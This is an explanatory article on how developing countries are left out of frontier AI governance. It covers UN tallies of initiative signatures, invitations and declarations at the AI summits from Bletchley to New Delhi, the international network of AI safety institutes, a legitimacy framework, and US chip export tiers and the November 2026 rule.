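# Perceived exclusion of developing countries from frontier AI governance

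## Which countries are left out, and of what

Governments and researchers in many developing countries complain that others are writing the rules for frontier AI without them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can hold a conversation, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics. The rules include US laws on which countries may buy the best AI chips and declarations on AI safety that governments sign at summits. The companies that train the models also decide, under their own safety policies, who may use a new one and when.

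"Developing countries" and "the Global South" have no agreed definitions, but both roughly mean low- and middle-income states, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. China counts itself among them, although it is also the world's second-largest AI power.

### How companies make frontier AI, and where

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images and code through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers until the network predicts the data well. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training takes a great deal of processing power ("compute"), which developers get by linking many thousands of specialised chips in one data centre.

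Few firms can supply what advanced AI requires. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a single provider holds 80% or more of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain. ASML in Europe sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. The three largest firms hold over 60% of the market in each of high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid online access to models.

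Building a leading AI supercomputer is expensive. A study of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, whose abstract The Living Library reprinted, identifies the leading machine in March 2025 as Colossus, owned by the American company xAI. It used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Hardware cost and power demand had been doubling every year, so the price of a leading machine has presumably risen a good deal since. Companies' share of AI supercomputing also grew, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

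According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions elsewhere produced 13. Private firms made 91% of the notable models.

The 75/15/10 split records where the machines stand, which is a different matter from who uses them. A hospital in Nairobi can rent time on a cluster in Virginia. It cannot stop the owner, or the owner's government, from ending the arrangement. Better global access to compute, in the panel's view, would make lagging countries less dependent and weaken the threat of such a withdrawal as a means of coercion. The 10% also has to cover Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, so the share of low- and middle-income states other than China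 must be very small. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, which an earlier group of experts published in 2024, contains a blunter figure: of the top 100 clusters capable of training large models, developing countries hosted none. (The experts presumably did not count China as developing.)

### Who signed what

The Advisory Body also counted signatures. Its members took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system, each spanning more than one region:

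- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and those of the G20 (both 2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, or GPAI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declarations of the first two AI summits, at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Of the 193 UN member states, seven were party to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, and 44 of the remaining 68 had joined only one or two. The United Nations published regional figures with the count, and these are starker than the total.

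| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The numbers depend heavily on the sample. Only G7 members could endorse a G7 statement, so no more than seven states could have had a full score. The experts left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, which came from bodies open to nearly every state. They also left out regional texts such as the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists among multilateral initiatives, and they did not count a state as involved just because the African Union or the European Union was. These choices are reasonable for testing how open groups like the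 G7 are, but they do not support the broader claim that 118 countries take no part in AI governance.

People who repeat the count tend to drop the qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the seven states as parties to all "current significant" global initiatives, more than a year after the newest item in the sample. The scientific panel wrote in July 2026, citing the UN's trade and development agency, that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states met in Geneva that same month for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. By then the American-led Pax Silica,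 a declaration on supply chains for chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, including Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. The figure of 118 therefore applies to mid-2024. A recount today would give a lower number, and zero if Geneva qualified as an initiative, though attending a meeting without binding decisions is a weak form of membership.

### Access, votes and priorities

A government that complains of exclusion may mean any of three things. It may lack access to chips, models or cloud services, or have access only on terms that a foreign government can change. It may lack a say in drafting rules that will affect it. Or it may take part in the discussions but lack recognition, because the agenda ignores its priorities. Typically the other delegates want to discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while its own ministers want to discuss electricity, training and data in local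 languages.

The Advisory Body took the recognition complaint seriously and named several subjects that regions care about but that seldom reach the agendas of the major initiatives, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in war. The more recent consultations before the Geneva meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments included those of both rich and poor countries, so the ranking is only indirect evidence of what developing countries want.

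Development and safety concerns also overlap. The United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and cited an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms in local languages. A Kenyan regulator who wants such harms on the agenda is asking for safety work on a different problem.

A country can be excluded in one way but not in others. Adan notes in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a 2023 post for the research centre GovAI, that Senegal was a member of GPAI, alongside Brazil, India, Mexico and Turkey. Yet Senegal had none of the world's leading computing clusters, according to figures from the UN AI Advisory Body. The Advisory Body's slides also show that the 118 states with no signature included nine of the top 60 AI nations, so a country can have considerable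 technical capacity and still sign nothing. In July 2026 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of heads of state, UN officials and technology executives, which made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Few forums have given poor countries' concerns such priority, but this does not provide the chips its members would need to train a frontier model.

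Rwanda, India and the United Arab Emirates all appear in discussions of the Global South, but they want different things. India chaired GPAI in 2024, when the partnership's New Delhi Declaration asked for more members from low- and middle-income countries, and France brought India into the G7's discussions in 2026. India already has influence and wants more, along with its own technology. Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025 and has built a large diplomatic role for its size. The Emirates are a high-income state and belong to the Global South only in a political sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks them with the United States at the top of its table of data-centre competitiveness. Its model gives the most weight to how quickly a site gets power, since a year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. An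 American licence for advanced chips would be worth a lot to the Emirates but little to Rwanda, at least until Rwanda has the power supply and skilled staff to use them.

### When a rule has the right to bind outsiders

Excluding a government from rule-making can offend it without making the rule any less valid. Distinguishing offence from invalidity requires an account of legitimacy, and the usual starting point is *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), which separates two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning to issue rules and attach costs to non-compliance or benefits to compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

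In their account, the right to rule has two parts. Those who run the institution must be morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance. Those subject to the rules must have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. These reasons hold whatever people think of a particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is useless.

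Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body gets its legitimacy from the consent of states, under which 118 missing signatures would rule out legitimacy. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring universal consent would give tyrannies a veto. A weak state that consents may also have little choice. Joining the World Trade Organization, for example, is hardly a free choice for such a state, because staying out would do it so much harm. Buchanan and Keohane do keep a strong presumption that legitimacy requires the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights.

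Beyond that, they propose three tests. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights. It must deliver benefits that people could not get otherwise, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would deliver significantly more. Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals. Its claim is stronger the more of these tests it meets and the more fully it meets them. Because outsiders often cannot check whether it meets them, and because people disagree about what fairness requires, the institution must also publish its reasons and let critics dispute whom it answers to and by what standards. On their reading, the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

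On this account, a G7 statement that places no demands on Malawi does not need Malawi's signature. The complaint of exclusion is stronger when a rule burdens outsiders who can neither see the reasoning behind it nor contest it. American chip controls do this, although the theory concerns international institutions and applies to national law only by analogy. The test of whether conduct matches stated goals is also hard to pass for a forum that speaks for humanity while a few members draft the text. The test of benefits favours small groups if they reduce a danger that nobody else can.

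Buchanan and Keohane also argue that support for an institution may be more stable when it rests on moral reasons than when it rests on self-interest or fear, because interests shift and threats lose credibility. Once people widely believe that an institution falls short, they argue, cooperation may fail until the institution reforms or another replaces it. These claims about behaviour are hypotheses in a work of philosophy.

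### What aggrieved states can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and gives complaint time to work, and a credible threat to leave gives the complaint more weight. Governments use voice when they make speeches at summits and vote for UN resolutions.

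A state can defect from an arrangement by leaving it, breaking it openly, evading it quietly or refusing to join. A state that nobody invited can only refuse or evade, since it has nothing to leave. It can still do damage. Adan points out that a single country could undo everyone else's precautions by failing to stop the publication of software useful for designing biological weapons.

Alternative supply means that a state leaves as a customer and buys chips or downloads models elsewhere, in practice mostly from China, which breaks no rule. Few other sellers offer leading-edge chips. Models are easier to replace, because some developers release the trained parameters for anyone to download, and a developer cannot take back a model already running on a user's own machines.

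The third result is a rival bloc, in which states leave a forum and set up their own institution, where they have a voice. Adan warned in 2023 that exclusion would leave a vacuum for China to fill. She offered two precedents, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment of the 1990s and the later Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Rich countries negotiated both largely among themselves, and she wrote that the agreements "seemingly faltered" because of the mistrust this caused. They are weak precedents because the decisive opposition came from the rich countries' own side. France walked out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

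A sceptic would argue that states may follow price and power however they feel about procedure. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, trace the deadlock in global AI governance to the interests of two countries. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential models to third parties. If they are right, including more countries in negotiations would not by itself break the deadlock. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025, which gives smaller states little reason to expect a reward for good behaviour.

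The sceptic's view also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Weak states join bodies they resent, so membership does not prove acceptance. Buying a cheap Chinese model does not prove resentment, because a ministry might have chosen it without any slight from Washington. Better evidence of resentment is a government that gives something up because of its grievance, by turning down the stronger product, forgoing money or protection, or avoiding American models even when they are no longer more expensive. A government that protests loudly and then signs on the original terms supports the sceptic's view.

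## Who was invited to the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Two of the seven initiatives that the UN Advisory Body counted came out of the AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The series has no treaty or permanent office. Each host chooses its own guests and drafts its own agenda, so an invitation to one summit does not entitle a country to attend the next. Between the first summit and the fourth, the number of states signing the main declaration tripled, and the text stopped mentioning frontier AI.

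### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven international organisations. The list leaves out anyone who declined, but it is a fair guide to whom the UK wanted to attend. The table sorts the 28 governments, including the UK's, by the World Bank's income groups for that year.

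| Income group | Governments | Which |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Upper-middle | 4 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle | 5 | India, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Ukraine |
| Low | 1 | Rwanda |

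Rwanda was the only country at Bletchley from the World Bank's lowest income group, which had 26 economies at the time. The bank's previous list, reproduced in APHN's *2023 World Bank Income levels* (2023), had 28, and the World Bank (2023) moved Guinea and Zambia up in July 2023 without moving any country down. The 28 states that signed the declaration alongside the EU have the same income breakdown as the guest list, because Chile, which signed without appearing on the list, and New Zealand, which attended but joined the declaration only in October 2024, are both high-income.

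The other guests came from an even narrower set of countries. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 20 of the 40 industry organisations were headquartered in the United States. Apart from Chinese institutions, the only academic and civil society organisations from developing countries, out of 46 in total, appear to be the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and Argentina's National University of Córdoba.

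The agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit was intentionally narrow. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singles out deliberate misuse of frontier models and loss of human control over them, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop domestic policies, including safety tests. Poorer countries' concerns also came up. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) notes a discussion of countries that lack the technology to build AI but will feel its effects, and Britain and its partners announced £80 million for responsible AI work in Africa.

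The second day's main business involved a smaller group of governments and developers, who agreed on state-led testing of new models before release. Ten countries signed, according to *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) by Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank.

Britain kept the meeting small mainly to act quickly. An announcement carried by the news site NEN promised "a small, but focused group" for urgent talks before developers released new models the following year. It also needed expertise, and because two of the summit's five objectives dealt with what developers should do and how to test their models, the companies had to attend. Britain also wanted the two largest AI powers in one room, and the UK government (2023) presented the declaration as an agreement of "leading AI nations" that included the United States and China. Prime Minister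 Rishi Sunak had defended China's invitation in a speech the week before, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

Expertise and speed explain only part of the list. Expertise explains why the United States, China and the companies were invited, but not Ireland, Spain or Switzerland, which had no significant frontier developer. Speed is a good argument against inviting 100 governments, but it does not explain the choice of these 27, since giving Ireland's, Spain's or Switzerland's seat to Ethiopia or Bangladesh would not have slowed the summit.

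### The GovAI argument for a wider list

Adan published her GovAI post shortly before the Bletchley summit. She mainly criticized the G7, the OECD and GPAI for excluding developing countries, and said the summit might be a partial exception. She also accepted much of the case for small forums: similar governments agree faster, few countries make the leading models, and rules written by a few states can spread, as the EU's data protection law did.

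She replied mainly that capabilities a handful of countries have today will reach many more as development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, and that any rules will then need the cooperation of states that had no part in designing them. She argued that governments that feel valued early are more likely to stay committed. She also said that an early agreement can fix a framing that later joiners find hard to accept, such as an emphasis on stopping the spread of technology, which can look like an obstacle to economic development.

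She also argued that developing countries have useful expertise, for example from labelling the data used to train models and from dealing with AI problems that rich countries seldom face. She considered it an ethical problem in itself that an AI system can cause misinformation, bias and job losses in countries whose governments had no say over the system.

### Seoul and the network of safety institutes

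The second summit, in May 2024, was smaller. The hosts, South Korea and Britain, added innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a closing statement, but China did not. A statement of intent on AI safety science had more lasting effects. The EU and ten countries signed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Research ICT Africa later pointed out that the signatories were still largely from the Global North.

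The statement led to a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models and study their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Germany and Italy were potential members until September 2024, when the American government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The network first met that November in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country. Their mission statement, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), set out plans to engage countries "at all levels of development" by sharing information and technical tools.

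In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists the same ten members as of July 2026. India, which announced its own safety institute in January 2025, is not among them.

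The network's members run joint tests, agree on common methods, and share results from their own evaluations when they choose to. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes the first joint exercise, which American, British and Singaporean experts led. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its ability in several languages. Anyone can download Llama's parameters, so a non-member with enough computing power could have run the same tests. Scientists from non-member governments also attended the San Francisco meeting, and the network's first guidance on best practice, from July 2026, is public.

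Early access to unreleased models is rarer and comes from agreements between developers and individual institutes. The director of the American institute told CSIS that all the leading developers had promised to work with the institute on tests. Companies at Bletchley made similar promises to the British. The mission statement does not give Kenya this access.

Countries outside the network mostly lose a say in how to measure risk. CSIS expected that EU regulators might draw on the network's work when writing rules for frontier developers, and a test that leaves out Hausa or Bengali would not warn them about faults that appear in those languages. Members openly bring national interests to these discussions. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Some of the money for including other countries has also gone. At the launch, the United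 States allotted $3.8 million for safe AI work in developing countries through its aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

### Paris, February 2025

France invited far more people to its AI Action Summit. The closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), describes participants from over 100 countries and covers digital divides, open AI models and sustainability. Climate Action counted 61 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories in total, including China.

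The two governments that refused to sign, the United States and Britain, had been central to the series from the start, and Britain had founded it. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation, while a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Another British spokesperson complained that the text contained little about global governance. Perceived exclusion therefore cannot explain their refusal, the most conspicuous defection in the series.

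At the Paris summit, civil society groups had a different grievance. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes that France gave them places on a steering committee and in working groups but restricted their access to the main summit. Research ICT Africa judged that Paris had fewer concrete results than the earlier summits, though it did produce a $400 million investment in public-interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental effects, whose 11 government members included Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco.

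### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first summit of the series in a developing country. Attendance figures range from 92 countries (Nalwoga, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026) to roughly 118 (The Pioneer, *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, 2026). The New Delhi Declaration's headline figure of 88 endorsements comprised 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Within days, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China and Russia.

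The declaration is not binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which is reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). For the most part the signatories "take note of" new initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that does not commit them to anything. One of these initiatives is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to computing power and other basic resources but does not require any signatory to supply them. Research ICT Africa describes the signatories as committed to formally adopting frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border digital infrastructure, but the text contains no such commitment.

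The declaration drops the subject of frontier risk and does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". The nearest passage is a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, in which the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Specialists still discussed frontier risk in New Delhi, mostly at side events such as AI Safety Connect.

Nalwoga, writing for the African technology policy centre CIPESA, called the summit a missed opportunity for Africa. Two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo. She counted 11 African endorsements (the embassy's list has 12) and concluded that either India had consulted African governments too little or the agenda did not match their priorities.

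The lists of signatories support her point about representation. African states were three of the 28 national signatories at Bletchley and 12 of the 87 on the embassy's list. Their share rose only from 11% to 14%, while Africa has 28% of the UN's members. By the 2023 income groups, the number of low-income signatories rose from one to four (Ethiopia, the Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda). Most of the additional signatories were neither African nor low-income.

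The signatures are weaker evidence of discontent. Togo sent a minister and Nigeria had signed at Bletchley, yet neither is on the embassy's list, and Nalwoga names no government that refused in protest. She mentions more ordinary obstacles, including too little money to attend such meetings regularly and weak coordination at home. A government lost nothing by signing or by staying off the list. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, so at least one African government took part in the preparations.

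Other critics were more concerned with companies than with countries. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit India with the first summit that was not by invitation only, with 600,000 recorded participants. But they report that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology firms attended, as do Hickok and colleagues, some of whom ran a side event there. Alanoca and Okolo also relay a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. They worry more that companies now define terms such as "sovereignty", so a government may say it has sovereign AI when it is really a customer, running its services on a foreign company's closed model that it cannot audit.

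### Whether the longer list cost the summits their substance

On one view, wider participation weakened what the summits agreed. At Bletchley, 28 states and the EU agreed on specific dangers, backed a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and started work on testing. At New Delhi, three times as many agreed to take note of voluntary playbooks. A text that Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States can all sign is unlikely to demand much. Research ICT Africa, which favours broad participation, found that the wider support came with minimal commitments and that no new coalition of middle powers emerged.

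The other view is that the summits lost substance for reasons unrelated to who was invited. The turn away from safety was already clear in Paris, at a summit hosted by a rich country weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Alanoca and Okolo describe New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with governments preferring to promote innovation and their own national companies. Critics from developing countries were not asking for less safety work. Research ICT Africa wants a safety agenda that puts targeted hate and election interference first. Bletchley's firmest results had come from about ten governments, which could keep working regardless of how many others attended the summits. The network finished its first guidance five months after New Delhi.

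The second view fits the record better, because the agenda changed with the politics of the hosts and of Washington. A long guest list may still make it harder to restore a strong text if a future host wants one. Four summits under four hosts are too few to separate the effect of the guest list from that of politics.

Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, 26 signed again at New Delhi. This fits Adan's claim that early inclusion keeps governments engaged, though a text without obligations is easy to sign. Her worry about framing has not come true so far, because Bletchley's emphasis on frontier risk, which might have put off later joiners, was the main theme for little more than a year.

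### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, which became certain only at the New Delhi meeting. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and take over in 2028, but in March 2026 Hickok and colleagues described both roles as unconfirmed. They found that the summits have no secretariat, no transparent process for choosing hosts and no way to check whether governments keep their promises from one summit to the next. India's priorities will carry over to the next summit only if Switzerland adopts them.

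Governments without a summit invitation can speak at the UN's dialogue on AI governance, which also met in Geneva. Alanoca and Okolo point to visa barriers and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities as obstacles to attending, and ask the organisers to support the participants who need it most. For a small ministry in a low-income country, the air fare and hotel bill may be a bigger obstacle than not being invited.

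## US limits on AI chip exports: the 2025 tiers and the November 2026 rule

Unlike the summit declarations, US export law imposes obligations, and it applies far outside the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, and US rules can cover even chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. Other governments can lobby BIS but have no vote in its decisions.

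BIS has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to about 40 countries in all, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits for almost every country, but the Trump administration abandoned it before anyone had to comply. The November 2026 rule, which is in force, adds five countries to the licence list and restricts data centres worldwide that serve Chinese companies.

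### How the rules count chips

Both rules express their limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which the industry treats as a standard unit, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

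The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives nearly the same total processing performance (TPP) for both. The strictest controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful chips with high performance for their area.

Dividing a legal limit by 15,832 turns it into a number of H100s. The 2025 rule set a national cap of 790 million TPP for most countries, and the 2026 rule restricts data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP:

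790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives almost exactly the first figure. TechCrunch rounded the second to 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The three tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the first rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It argued that advanced models could help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also argued that exporting the chips used to train such models to any country, even a close ally, raised the risk that the chips would reach China. But if foreign companies could not get chips in quantity, the agency reasoned, the world would lose much of AI's benefit in fields such as medicine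 and education, and American developers needed sites abroad for their own data centres. BIS therefore required a licence for every country and wrote exemptions that depended on where the buyer was based. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers.

- The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence, once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on.
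- The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Libya and Sudan. BIS kept its existing policy of normally refusing them.
- The middle tier contained everyone else, roughly 150 countries. Nearly all developing countries were in it, along with Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland.

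BIS's criteria for the top tier were that a country's government had measures against diversion and that its companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests the country shared with the United States. CSIS inferred that the capacity to enforce export controls mattered more than loyalty, since Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy but were not in the top tier. The division between the top and middle tiers therefore did not follow wealth, although no developing country was in the top tier.

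A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence if the seller sent BIS a certificate. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against the national cap, which covered 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips.

A company that wanted to run large data centres could apply for approved status. It had to meet security requirements and disclose its business with the governments and armed forces of bottom-tier countries. According to CSIS, it also had to show that it was cutting Chinese suppliers out of its supply chain. An approved company got its own allowance for each country, which did not count against the national cap.

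| Limit in the 2025 rule | Million TPP | H100 equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National cap after government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| Approved company, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Top-tier companies could also build data centres in the middle tier under a single authorisation. They could put no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US-based companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

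Critics were right that the rule would hold most of the world back on purpose. BIS set the approved companies' allowances to match clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. But people in the middle tier could still use American models over the internet and download open-weight ones, although BIS put new controls on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models. BIS said they could also train any model short of the frontier.

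CSIS stressed how quickly the national cap would tighten. It estimated that the cap of 49,901 H100s was equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, about 13,200 of the GB300 after that, and about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The total computing power allowed would stay the same, because each newer chip does more work, but a country limited to that total would fall further behind as the leading clusters grew. The cap was already only a quarter of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus cluster in March 2025.

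### Why Washington dropped the 2025 rule

Companies were due to start complying with the 2025 tier rule on 15 May, but earlier that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. The Commerce Department said at the time that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status.

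Governments that resented the rule therefore got what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much developing countries' objections contributed. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, had campaigned publicly against the rule, and several European allies were in the middle tier. CSIS had expected the new administration to keep and extend the rule, partly because it gave Washington something to bargain with.

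The replacement took 18 months, during which policy both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China itself with case-by-case review, under certain conditions. In May 2026, BIS reminded sellers that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed a licence, after doubts about whether those in countries such as Malaysia could buy advanced chips freely (Quartz, 2026).

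### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it took effect three days later, before the agency had considered any public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers and the caps.

Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion there "higher than normal". The change raises the number of countries under such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

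The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore equip their data centres in Malaysia without a licence, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same chips.

BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials will consider whether a sale is contrary to American security or foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. There is no cap, so a Brazilian company might receive more chips than the 2025 rule would have allowed, or none. Under the 2025 rule, it would have known how many it could expect. The repeal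 also removed the exemption for small orders, so even a university in São Paulo that wants a few dozen H100s appears to need a licence.

The United Arab Emirates is not among the five and gets better terms. Most sales there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and buyers on a list of approved organisations need no licence.

A separate restriction applies to data centres in every country. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit applies only to the computing power these customers receive, so a large data centre with few Chinese clients may fall below it. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites, because BIS adds up the power of data centres that share workloads. The restriction also covers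 a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company. If an operator cannot or will not say enough about who owns its customers, BIS presumes the seller knew the chips would go to a restricted data centre.

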